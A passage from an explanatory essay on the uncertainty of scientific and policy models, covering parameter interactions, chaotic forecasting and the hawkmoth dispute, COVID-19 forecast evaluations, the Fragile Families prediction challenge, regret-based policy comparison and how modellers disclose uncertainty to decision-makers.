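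A combination can lie in a corner even if none of its parameters is extreme. With ten parameters, it is enough for each to be a quarter of its range away from the middle, because many moderate distances add up to a large one. This matters most for modellers who start from central values and vary one parameter at a time. All their runs stay inside the sphere, so with ten parameters they never try the combinations that make up 99.7 percent of the space. They also can't detect interactions, which appear only when at least two parameters change together.

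A model with k parameters has 2^k − k − 1 possible interactions, one for each group of two or more parameters. That is 4 interactions for three parameters, 26 for five and 1,013 for ten. (Puy and Saltelli give 1,024, which also counts the ten single parameters and the empty group.) Most of these interactions are usually negligible. In the CovidSim study, three of the 19 inputs explained at least half of the variance in deaths. But a modeller has to run the model many times to find out which interactions matter.

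A single run of a large model may take days. In UOC's *How to build more useful mathematical models for society* (2020), Saltelli complains that some models become so big and slow that nobody can study their properties. Their makers may then report a narrow range only because the models run too slowly to explore a wider one, and users may mistake the narrow range for accuracy.

### Does detail create uncertainty or reveal it?

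A simple model can give a narrow range of estimates because it leaves out sources of uncertainty. In the earlier comparison of the SIR and SEIR models, the SIR model gave an R0 of exactly 3 because it has no delay before people become infectious. The SEIR model adds that delay as a parameter. If the delay is known only to be between three and seven days, the model gives an R0 between 4.8 and 7.2. But if the true delay is five days, R0 is 6, and every value in the SEIR model's range is closer to 6 than 3 is.

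The output's variance measures how far the results spread, but not how far all of them may be from the truth. Part of the increase in variance follows from the law of total variance, because letting a previously fixed parameter vary adds variance, on average, unless the parameter has no effect. The uncertainty about the delay already existed, but the SIR model's variance did not include it.

Detail creates uncertainty when it replaces something that people can measure directly. Suppose a water authority measures farmers' water withdrawals to within 10 percent. A modeller could instead calculate the withdrawals from the irrigated area, the water each hectare needs and the share that reaches the crop. If each of these three figures has an independent error of 20 percent, the calculated withdrawals have an error of about 35 percent.

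Puy and colleagues accept that detail does not automatically increase uncertainty. They describe their position as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful", and they value detailed models for exploring unexpected behaviour. They object mainly to detailed models whose makers report precise results without examining the uncertainty.

### Why weather forecasting is different

Their argument concerns models that nobody can check against data. Weather forecasts can be checked, and they have become more accurate over the past half-century as weather models have become far more detailed. Better observations explain part of the improvement, but the extra detail has clearly not ruined the forecasts.

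Forecasters can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. Suppose a model's temperature forecasts have a typical error of 3.0 degrees, and a more detailed version reduces it to 2.7. If the daily errors are independent, ten forecasts determine each figure only to within about 0.7 degrees, too rough to show the improvement, but a thousand determine it to within 0.07. If the new detail had made the forecasts worse, forecasters would have found out in the same way and could have removed it. They also start each forecast from fresh observations, which limits how far errors can grow.

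Such checks help only if people act on them. Saltelli retells a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked on month-ahead weather forecasts for the US Army Air Corps during the Second World War. Statisticians in the unit found the forecasts no better than chance. When the forecasters asked to stop making them, they were told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Alonso complained of a similar waste in urban planning, where the main investigators usually left within one to five years and continued revision was rare.

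Epidemic modellers can check some of the detail they add to a model. They can soon tell from daily case counts whether adding a process improves the forecast for the next week, but they cannot test assumptions about second vaccine doses before anyone has received one.

### When detail is worth adding

According to *Models and numbers*, adding detail is guaranteed to make a model more reliable only if the new processes are essential, well understood and reliably estimated. But a modeller who waited for all three conditions to be met would leave out too much. If the true delay in the SEIR example is five days, leaving it out makes R0 wrong by 3, while roughly guessing three or seven days makes it wrong by only 1.2.

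A modeller should add a process if a rough estimate of its effect is likely to be closer to the truth than zero. If the effect is weak and the data are poor, zero may be the better estimate. When there are no data to decide this, the modeller can run the model with several plausible values for the effect and leave the process out if the output hardly changes. Puy and colleagues report that the irrigation parts of many global water models need a lot of computing but give much the same results as a straight-line formula based on the irrigated area, so most of that detail adds little.

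Detail is also necessary when the decision depends on it, even if it makes the range of results very wide. The minister who is considering a delay to second doses should see the detailed model's results. If the ranges for the two policies overlap almost completely, the modeller should compare the policies in pairs of runs that use the same parameter values. If one policy does better in nearly every pair, the minister can choose it even though the number of infections remains very uncertain.

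## Prediction when the causes are poorly known

According to *Models and numbers*, a model's predictive value falls rapidly if the target system is highly complex or its causal interactions are largely unknown, even when the model describes current processes accurately. Such a model can forecast badly because small errors grow, conditions move outside the range of the data, people react to policies and forecasts, or nobody knows what an intervention will do. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

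### How a good description becomes a bad forecast

Errors grow fastest in chaotic systems. Suppose that fish in a pond breed once a week. If their number this week is a fraction x of the most the pond can hold, next week's fraction is 4x(1 − x). A pond that starts 30 percent full will be 45 percent full after eight weeks, but one that starts 30.1 percent full will be 72 percent full. In this system a small error doubles every week on average, so counting the fish ten times as accurately extends the useful forecast by only about three weeks.

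A change in conditions can ruin a forecast even when the system is not chaotic. Suppose a region has 10,000 cases of a disease a week, and the number has been falling by 10 percent a week. One percent of the cases come from a new variant that doubles every week, while the rest keep falling at the same rate. A model fitted to the decline predicts 8,100 cases two weeks from now, which is close to the true number of about 8,400. For the eighth week it predicts 4,300, but the true number will be nearly 30,000, about seven times as many.

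*An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) gives the ozone hole as an example. After industry released CFCs, chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds opened the hole. A model without those reactions would not have produced it from any starting conditions.

People also change their behaviour when a policy changes. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that relationships estimated from past data depend partly on what people expected at the time, so a new policy can alter the relationships an adviser uses to predict its effect. Suppose records show that households spent 90 cents of every extra dollar they earned, because past pay rises were permanent. An adviser might then expect a one-off payment of $1,000 to raise spending by $900. But households that know the payment will not be repeated may spread it over twenty years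 and spend only $50 in the first year.

Forecasts, like policies, can change how people behave. Suppose that 100,000 people would catch a disease next month if nobody changed their behaviour, and that every 1,000 cases in the published forecast alarm people enough to prevent 500. If the forecast is 100,000, only 50,000 people will fall ill, and the forecast will look badly wrong even though it helped. A forecast of 67,000 would come true, since 100,000 minus half of 67,000 is about 67,000. A modeller who knows how strongly people react to forecasts can allow for it, but hardly anyone knows this in a new epidemic.

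*Reflexivity and fragility* (Northcott 2022) distinguishes reflexivity, where studying a target influences it, from fragility, where a relationship holds only intermittently or briefly. The response to epidemic forecasts could be both reflexive and fragile, because people who stayed at home after the first alarming forecast may ignore the fifth.

### Correlation and intervention

Not knowing the causes is most harmful when someone intervenes to change the outcome. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm.

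Suppose that X is the number of books in a child's home and Y is the child's school grades. Both are in units of their standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.6. One explanation is that books improve grades:

Y = 0.6X + other influences

Another is that a third factor Z, such as the parents' education, drives both:

X = 0.775Z + other influences

Y = 0.775Z + other influences

The second model gives the same correlation, because 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.6. In both models the best prediction of a child's grades is 0.6 times the number of books, with a typical error of 0.8. A school that wants to know which new pupils may struggle can use either model, and more data of the same kind cannot show which is right.

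If a charity then gives each family enough books to raise X by one standard deviation, grades will rise by 0.6 under the first model but stay the same under the second, because the gift does not change the parents' education. Books could also have an effect of 0.3, with the parents accounting for the rest of the correlation, or even a harmful effect of −0.2, masked by a strong influence from the parents.

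An experiment can settle whether giving families books improves their children's grades. If a charity chooses the families by lot, the parents' education will be about the same in families that receive books and those that don't, and any lasting difference in grades must come from the books or from chance. Governments can rarely assign lockdowns or interest rates by lot, so they often have to rely on models whose causal assumptions nobody has tested this way.

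### The fish-pond dispute

Forecasters cannot measure the starting point of a chaotic system exactly, so they usually run the model from many plausible starting points and report probabilities. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that this works only if the equations are exactly right, because even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to give probabilities that people can safely use for decisions.

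Their example is the fish pond. A student uses the rule 4x(1 − x), but the true law is slightly different. With u standing for x(1 − x), the student's rule is 4u, and the true law in their example works out as 3.92u + 0.32u². In any one week the two results differ by at most 0.005. From the same starting point, however, they soon separate:

| Week | Student's model | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
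| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By the tenth week the model has the pond nearly empty when it is a third full.

Frigg and colleagues ran both laws from 1,024 nearby starting points and divided the possible populations into 32 equal intervals. The two sets of probabilities agreed fairly well after two and four weeks, but after eight they hardly overlapped, and the student considered the actual outcome very unlikely. When the team repeated the calculation from 2,048 randomly chosen starting points, the student's eight-week probabilities agreed with the correct ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as misleading as in the first example.

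Even the four-week forecasts were not good enough to bet on. In the story, the student opens a casino that takes bets on the population four weeks ahead and uses the model to set the odds. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 1 percent, the casino pays £100 for a winning £1 bet. If the true probability is 5 percent, that bet returns £5 on average. The gamblers had no better information than the casino and bet on every outcome within a fixed range of odds. The casino started with £1 million and went bust from every one of the 2,048 starting positions, usually after a few rounds. In the first example, it could stay in business if it treated every outcome as at least 20 percent likely, so that it never offered long odds.

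Frigg and colleagues call the damage from small structural errors the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect of small errors in the starting point. They use the mathematics of structural stability to argue that it is common. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only slightly. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should first have to show that it is structurally stable. They admit that they find this step plausible but know of no rigorous proof.

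Nabergall and colleagues reply that a lack of structural stability means only that at least one nearby model behaves in a qualitatively different way. It does not show how many nearby models do so, how far their forecasts diverge or how soon. Astronomers can predict the planets well even though the solar system is not structurally stable.

They also object to the way Frigg and colleagues measure closeness. They prove that adding a small enough amount of any bounded function to the student's rule keeps the difference after one week below any chosen limit. Some of these "close" models soon diverge far from the original, while others stay near it forever. One example from such a large set shows that a small error can ruin a forecast, but not that the errors modellers usually make will do so. Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, likewise treat the case against climate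 models as an argument by analogy, whose strength depends on how closely those models resemble the pond.

The pond's true law is less contrived than this reply suggests. It changes one coefficient by 2 percent and adds a small term, and a biologist could easily make an error of that size. But the pond magnifies errors unusually quickly. An error of 0.005 that doubles every week reaches 0.64 after seven weeks, which is why the forecast fails in about two months. If errors doubled once a year instead, the same mistake would do little harm to a forecast for next month.

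Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural errors sometimes matter more than errors in the starting point. For example, a week or more before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in 2012, the European weather model accurately predicted its landfall, while the American model predicted that it would head out to sea. Nabergall and colleagues want modellers to examine such evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail, so the dispute is still open.

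Both sides agree that the student's model fails, but they disagree about what to assume about an untested model. Nabergall and colleagues are more convincing on the mathematics, because the theorems do not establish how fast forecasts go wrong. But Frigg and colleagues are right that a model's closeness to the truth does not by itself make its probabilities safe to bet on. A forecaster can check probabilities by counting how often the predicted outcomes occur, and the COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually large set of forecasts to check.

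### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Forecast Hub in April 2020 with the national public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Research groups, companies and individuals sent the Hub their forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcome. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

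*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts of weekly deaths from 28 models, including an ensemble that combined the submitted forecasts, over 79 weeks from late April 2020 to late October 2021. A simple baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on how much the number had changed from week to week.

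The scoring method rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses. For a single 95 percent range, the score is:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance of the outcome from the range

If a team predicts 80 to 120 deaths and 130 people die, its score is 40 + 40 × 10 = 440. A range of 60 to 140 would have scored 80, and lower is better. The full score combines several ranges with the error of the central forecast. The averages across all states and weeks were:

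| | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Best model's score | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Models that beat the baseline | 11 | 19 |

Forecasts of deaths were less accurate further ahead. Across the teams that covered all 50 states, the error was about 76 percent higher at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors were about three to four times as high at 20 weeks as at one. The largest part of the increase came from predicting too few deaths, because the models did not allow enough for the possibility that deaths would rise again.

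Yet the models' advantage over the baseline grew as they forecast further ahead. The best model's score was 30 percent lower than the baseline's at one week and 43 percent lower at four. Last week's number predicts next week's well but next month's poorly, so a model can be more useful at four weeks even though its own forecast is less accurate.

The individual models' 95 percent ranges were often too narrow. They contained the outcome 31 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model, and less than half the time for three of them. The ensemble's ranges contained it 90 percent of the time. The ensemble's overall error was 39 percent lower than the baseline's, and it was the only model to beat the baseline in every location.

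The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the best single models, two of which had errors 36 and 37 percent lower than the baseline's. But the models' rankings changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, and nobody could have known in advance which one to choose. The ensemble seldom made the best forecast for a given place and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time.

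Combining models did not remove the errors they shared. The forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the outcome less than 80 percent of the time. Only 7 of the 28 models explicitly assumed that people would change their behaviour during the forecast period.

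COVID-19 cases were harder to predict than deaths. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts for the nation, the states and the counties in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. At state level, only seven teams did better than a baseline that repeated the latest count. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95 percent ranges contained the outcome less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, as Omicron spread, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's range in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

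A plausible explanation for the difference between cases and deaths is that most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, and many already appear in the case counts. Case forecasters had no such early signal. A forecast of deaths therefore depends mainly on events that have already happened, while a forecast of cases depends much more on how people are about to behave.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

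Social scientists have tested prediction in a field with plentiful data and little agreement about causes. The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand American children since their birth around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe a contest in which 160 teams used the study's data to predict how these families would be doing when the child was 15.

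The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also saw the outcomes at age 15 for half the families, which they could use to build their models. The six outcomes were the child's grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, eviction from the home, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes they had kept back, using this measure:

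R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model)/(squared errors of predicting the average for everyone)

R² works like the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of a river model, with 1 for a perfect match. The best results were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is only 11 percent smaller than it would be from predicting the average for every family. For an R² of 0.05, it is less than 3 percent smaller.

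The organisers also built a simple model with four variables, three describing the mother at the child's birth and one describing the family when the child was nine. The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly more accurate. The errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the families that one team found hard to predict were generally hard for the others too.

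To find out why life outcomes were hard to predict, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They divide the prediction error into two parts. Learning error arises because a team has too few families to estimate the pattern well, and more data would reduce it. Irreducible error arises because families with identical records can still have different outcomes. Something important may have happened after the last survey, or the survey may not have asked about it or may have recorded it too crudely. A larger sample with the same questions would not reduce this error.

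Forty interviews cannot show how large each part is, but they make it doubtful that a better algorithm alone would have solved the problem. The contest's outcomes also came six years after the last data, so its results are of little use for judging predictions one month ahead.

A policy can improve people's lives even when individual outcomes are hard to predict. Suppose a tutoring programme raises grades by 0.3 standard deviations and half of all children take part. That is a worthwhile effect, but participation would explain only about 2 percent of the variation in grades. This is the reverse of the books example, where a variable predicted well but might have had no effect.

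### Where prediction works without causal knowledge

The successful death forecasts did not depend on a full account of the causes. Some of the best models in the Forecast Hub represented how the disease spreads, while others mostly extended statistical patterns. Adding other data, such as travel data, did not guarantee better results. The successful forecasts were all made only a few weeks ahead and could be corrected with new figures every week.

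Totals can also be predictable when individual cases are not. Suppose each of 10,000 families has a 5 percent chance of eviction, independently of the others. A city can expect about 500 evictions, and almost certainly between 430 and 570, although nobody can say which families will lose their homes. This forecast works while conditions stay stable, but a recession raises every family's risk at once, so the errors no longer cancel.

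Users can learn how much to trust a forecast by checking it frequently. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model land*, argue that decisions are more robust when based on the best estimate of real quantities rather than on the optimal quantities inside an imperfect model. If a model's 95 percent ranges contained only half the outcomes in past waves, a hospital manager should plan for a much wider range in the next one. This correction requires a record of similar situations, which a manager facing a new disease does not have.

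### Comparing policies when forecasts fail

Planners face deep uncertainty when they cannot agree on a model or on the probabilities of its inputs. They can still ask how each policy would perform under a range of assumptions. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (2024) describes how American researchers formed a Scenario Modelling Hub, separate from the Forecast Hub, for this kind of longer-term work in December 2020.

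Silva and colleagues suggest that modellers compare school closures with alternatives such as better ventilation. Suppose a model gives the following total harm, in some agreed unit that covers both illness and lost schooling:

| Policy | Little spread in schools | Moderate spread | Heavy spread | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 20 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Improve ventilation | 25 | 35 | 60 | 10 |
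| Close schools | 50 | 45 | 50 | 30 |

A policy's regret is how much more harm it causes than the best policy in the same scenario. With heavy spread, for example, keeping schools open causes 100 units of harm and the best policy, closing them, causes 50, so the regret of keeping them open is 50. Ventilation is the best policy in only one scenario, but its regret is never more than 10 units. A minister can choose it without knowing how likely each scenario is.

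The result depends on which scenarios the modeller includes. Suppose the modeller adds one in which the disease spreads heavily in schools and ventilation hardly helps, with harms of 100, 95 and 50. The maximum regret for ventilation rises to 45, and closing schools becomes the choice with the smallest maximum regret. People may find it even harder to agree on a unit of harm than on the scenarios.

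Comparing policies still requires causal knowledge. An error in the number of people infected today may affect the forecasts for every policy equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but an error about what ventilation does will make that policy alone look better or worse than it is. In the example of the books, comparing policies would be useless until somebody knew whether books affect grades.

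A model can at least show which facts the choice depends on. Here the minister would learn that spread in schools and the effect of ventilation matter most, and could order a trial of ventilation in some classrooms before deciding for the whole country. According to *Models and numbers*, one of the major uses of models is to show where people need new data, and models helped in this way during the 2009 influenza pandemic.

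### Simple rules early in a crisis

*Models and numbers* suggests that simple heuristics may work better than sophisticated models when a crisis is imminent or has just begun. According to the paper, a graph of cases and deaths, with some basic statistics, is enough for most first decisions. Many Western politicians said that the situation in Italy, which they could see without a model, had spurred them to act in 2020.

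The best argument for a simple rule is speed. If cases grow at 0.2 per day, they quadruple in a week, so a government that waits a week for a better model will face an outbreak four times as large. Results from the Forecast Hub also give a simple rule some support, since nine of 27 models of deaths did no better than a baseline that repeated last week's number, and most models of cases did worse than their baseline. But the better models and the ensemble clearly beat the baseline for deaths, and these results come from a pandemic already under way.

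A simple rule is also a model, and it can fail for the same reasons. In 1976 American officials feared an influenza epidemic like that of 1918, which had killed about 500,000 Americans. The population had since doubled, so a simple calculation suggested a million deaths. The government began an unprecedented vaccination campaign, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccine had a serious neurological side effect. *Models and numbers* recounts this case as a warning about overconfident prediction, but the warning also applies to simple rules.

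Extending the current trend also fails once growth starts to slow, and a graph of cases cannot show which measure to take. In December 2020 New Zealand's prime minister said that epidemic models and knowledge of the country's hospital capacity had led the government in March and April to switch from slowing the epidemic to trying to eliminate the virus. This is a politician's account, given after the event, but it describes models helping at the stage when simple rules are supposed to be better.

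The paper gives examples but does not systematically compare governments that used simple rules with governments that used models. The examples are hard to interpret because Taiwan and South Korea, which acted early, also had recent experience of SARS and better data from early testing. The case for simple rules is most plausible for the decision to act at all, when the danger is growing quickly and the first measures are easy to reverse. A government that must choose between closing schools and closing its border needs some estimate of what each would do, which it cannot get from case counts alone.

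## Telling users how uncertain a model is

When a minister uses a model to compare school policies, or a manager uses one to order hospital beds, they depend on choices that someone else made in building it. This dependence is the starting point of the argument that there is a moral duty to tell such users how uncertain the result is.

### Why modellers owe users an account

If a forecast of how many hospital beds will be needed is too low, patients suffer, while the modeller may only have to publish a correction. Patients and hospital managers cannot see which equations the modeller rejected or how wide a range the modeller chose for each parameter. Often they also cannot learn from experience how much to trust the forecast.

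Suppose a forecaster's 95 percent ranges contain the outcome only 70 percent of the time. Someone who uses a new forecast every day will see about nine misses in a month instead of one or two, and will soon learn to widen the ranges. A town that relies on a single forecast of a major flood has a 70 percent chance of seeing the river stay within the range, and would then have no reason to suspect that the range was too narrow.

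Doctors who run clinical trials have a similarly unequal relationship with participants, and regulators require them to tell participants about the risks. Silva and colleagues point out that epidemic modellers have no comparable regulation or agreed ethical framework. They think modellers may leave public health ethics aside if they work purely for science, but not if their models are meant to guide policy.

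The duty to tell users how uncertain a model is matters more for predictions than for explanations. Other scientists can check an explanation of a past epidemic against the records, and they usually have time to find a mistake before anybody acts on it. The user of a prediction has to act before anyone knows the outcome, and the modeller's account of the uncertainty may be the only guide to how wrong the prediction could be. The difference is one of degree, because a government that uses an explanation of the last epidemic to prepare for the next one is also making a prediction.

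### What to disclose

The epidemiologist in the earlier example forecast 1.35 million infections in 28 days, with a 95 percent range of 220,000 to 8.4 million. A short statement could tell a health ministry what that range means:

| What to disclose | Statement for the 28-day forecast |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Judging whether hospitals will need extra beds. Unsuitable for comparing lockdown measures. |
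| Boundary and omissions | One closed population, with no travellers, no change in behaviour and no slowing as people become immune. |
| Data quality | 1,000 reported cases. Tests find about 20 percent of infections, but the share could be anywhere from 9 to 44 percent. |
| What the modeller varied | The share detected and the growth rate. |
| What the modeller held fixed | The exponential equation, and a steady level of testing. |
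| What the range leaves out | A recent change in testing. If the share detected has doubled in two weeks, the forecast is about eight times too high. |

Without the last row, a user would probably take the range as a limit on everything that could go wrong.

A range also cannot show how good the evidence behind it is. In 1990 the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP, which puts a judgement of quality next to the number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the number of people infected at the start of the forecast, an entry might look like this:

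| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 5,000 |
| Unit | People infected in the country today |
| Spread | 2,300 to 11,000 (95 percent range) |
| Assessment | Probably too narrow, because nobody has checked whether testing has changed |
| Pedigree | Proxy 2, empirical basis 2, method 3, validation 0 |

The pedigree describes how people produced the number. Experts score it on several criteria, here from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). The proxy score is 2 because reported cases are only a rough stand-in for infections, and the validation score is 0 because nobody has compared the estimate with an independent one, such as one from an antibody survey. Two estimates can have the same spread but very different pedigrees, so a user who saw only the spread would trust them equally.

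The scores are judgements, and two experts may give different ones. They do not convert into a wider range, so a user learns that the evidence is weak but not how far off the number may be. They are most useful together with a sensitivity analysis. For example, the growth rate accounts for 82 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the 28-day forecast, so a poor pedigree for the growth rate should worry the ministry more than one for the share detected.

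*Five lessons to improve how models serve society* describes Saltelli as working on sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis to the whole process that produces evidence for policy. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether anyone has made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is to suit an argument, and asks whether the model addresses the right question. For a model of school closures, a sensitivity analysis might show that the result depends mostly on how easily children infect each other. An auditor would also ask why the modeller compared only open and closed schools, who chose that comparison, and why the output leaves out lost learning. The audit doesn't produce a number, and its value depends on the auditor's independence and knowledge of the subject.

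### The 2020 manifesto

In June 2020, while governments were relying heavily on epidemic models, 22 researchers published a manifesto for responsible modelling. Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020), in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, made five demands:

- Mind the assumptions. Modellers should vary everything uncertain at the same time, including the equations and the boundaries. When three members of the group did this for forecasts of irrigated land, the estimates varied more than fivefold. Some inputs are little more than guesses. A model that guides British transport policy, for example, needs the number of passengers who will travel in each car three decades from now.
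- Mind the hubris. Modellers should look for the best balance between detail and error, as in O'Neill's conjecture.
- Mind the framing. Modellers should match the model to its purpose and state the values behind it. The US Army Corps of Engineers used a model of shoreline erosion to support cost–benefit assessments of beach projects, although the cost–benefit model could not predict realistically how waves erode a beach.
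- Mind the consequences. A precise number can push other estimates and concerns out of view. The World Health Organization's figure of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa came from a scenario that raised ten uncertain probabilities by 10 percent each, with no evidence that they were equally uncertain.
- Mind the unknowns. Modellers should say when they do not know. The American epidemiologist Anthony Fauci once told a politician, "there is no number-answer to your question".

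Saltelli and colleagues also put obligations on users. They say that anyone who uses a model should demand an analysis of its uncertainty, and that politicians should not shift their own responsibility onto a model of their choosing. This is fair, since modellers cannot ensure that politicians read the caveats.

The manifesto supports its demands with examples, but does not compare decisions made with and without the disclosure it calls for. Some of the demands take a lot of work to meet. Even the CovidSim study, which ran the model thousands of times, did not vary its equations. A modeller with only a weekend to advise a government can still list the parts of the model that were not varied.

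### What researchers report in practice

*Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines* (Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues, 2022) examines how often scientists report uncertainty to one another. It covers 480 papers from the end of 2019, taken from two journals in each of seven fields: climate science, ecology, evolution, health science, neuroscience, oceanography and political science. Each paper was checked for four sources of uncertainty: the outcome that the model explains or predicts, the explanatory variables, the parameters, and the structure of the model.

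No field consistently reported all four kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty in the explanatory variables was reported least often. Even in the best fields, oceanography and climate science, just under a quarter of papers reported it. Readers who do not know how large the errors in these variables are cannot correct a slope that the errors have flattened.

A preprint of the survey, *How is model-related uncertainty quantified and reported in different disciplines?*, gives more detail, though it used a slightly different set of papers. Almost all the papers in political and health science reported uncertainty in parameters, compared with about 60 percent in ecology. Simmonds and colleagues attribute the difference to the custom in political and health science of printing standard errors or 95 percent ranges. In every field, authors rarely carried the uncertainty through to their conclusions,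 even when they had reported it earlier in the paper.

Some of the missing reports are harmless. For example, researchers running an experiment usually know who received the treatment. The survey also covered only two journals per field. The team checked whether authors reported an uncertainty, but not whether they had calculated it well, so a paper could pass on all four counts with ranges that were far too narrow.

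In 2019 researchers reported large declines in German insect populations, and journalists wrote of an "insect Armageddon". When other researchers later allowed for uncertainty in the structure of the model, only one of the five reported declines remained clear. Insects may still be declining, but by leaving out this uncertainty, the original analysis made the evidence look stronger than it was.

### Three numbers that lost their uncertainty

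When swine flu infected American soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, early in 1976, scientists did not know whether it would spread. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn, then stopped after reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the vaccination programme for the government in 1978, found that the experts who backed it had thought an epidemic possible but had given officials no probability.

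A stated probability might have changed the timing of the vaccinations more than the decision to make the vaccine. If officials had been told of a 10 percent chance of a million deaths, they would still have had reason enough to produce doses, because the expected loss would have been 100,000 lives. But a 90 percent chance of no epidemic would have strengthened the case for storing the doses until the virus reappeared, as some advisers suggested.

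In 1997, after a winter of heavy snow, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would rise to 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. It did not say how far off such forecasts usually were. The city prepared levees two or three feet higher than the forecast. The river rose past 54 feet, flooded much of the city and forced most of its roughly 50,000 residents to leave.

Suppose a model forecasts that a river will rise to 49 feet, and the levees can hold back 52 feet of water. If the errors in such forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 feet, there is a 23 percent chance that the river will rise above the levees. A mayor who was told this along with the forecast would hardly regard three feet as a safe margin.

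In March 2020, Imperial College's Report 9 estimated that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody tried to control the epidemic and people did not change their behaviour. The government introduced a lockdown a week later, so those conditions were never met. But politicians and journalists often repeated the number as a forecast, and some critics later treated the lower death toll as proof that the model had failed. The same report contained scenarios with far fewer deaths, including one with 8,700.

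Saltelli and colleagues complain that a figure such as 510,000 deaths suggests two reliable digits. The modellers varied only one parameter, R0, which gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. They kept the share of infected people who die at about 0.9 percent. Deaths rise in proportion to this share, so varying it alone from 0.6 to 1.2 percent would have given a range of 340,000 to 680,000.

Report 9 stated the condition, but people dropped it when they repeated the number, just as authors dropped the caveats from the 70 percent figure for irrigation. Modellers can make a condition harder to drop by putting it in the same phrase as the number, as in "510,000 deaths if nobody does anything".

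The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, criticised planning around a single "reasonable worst-case scenario" and recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. It also found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not sufficiently challenged the advice they did receive. The inquiry's November 2025 report on political decisions praised the quality of the scientific advice, but found that the government had made that advice less useful by failing to set clear objectives.

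The 2025 report also shows how easily a model's uncertainty range gets lost. Its most widely quoted finding was that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. Imperial modellers had published the same difference in 2021, estimating that deaths would have fallen from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the second figure. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. The whole range supports locking down earlier, but it is much less precise than the headline figure.

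### Do people trust a number less when they see its range?

Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

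| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Number alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a statement in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were small enough to be due to chance, but the statement in words clearly reduced trust. When the team pooled its first four experiments, with 4,249 participants, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a statement in words lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

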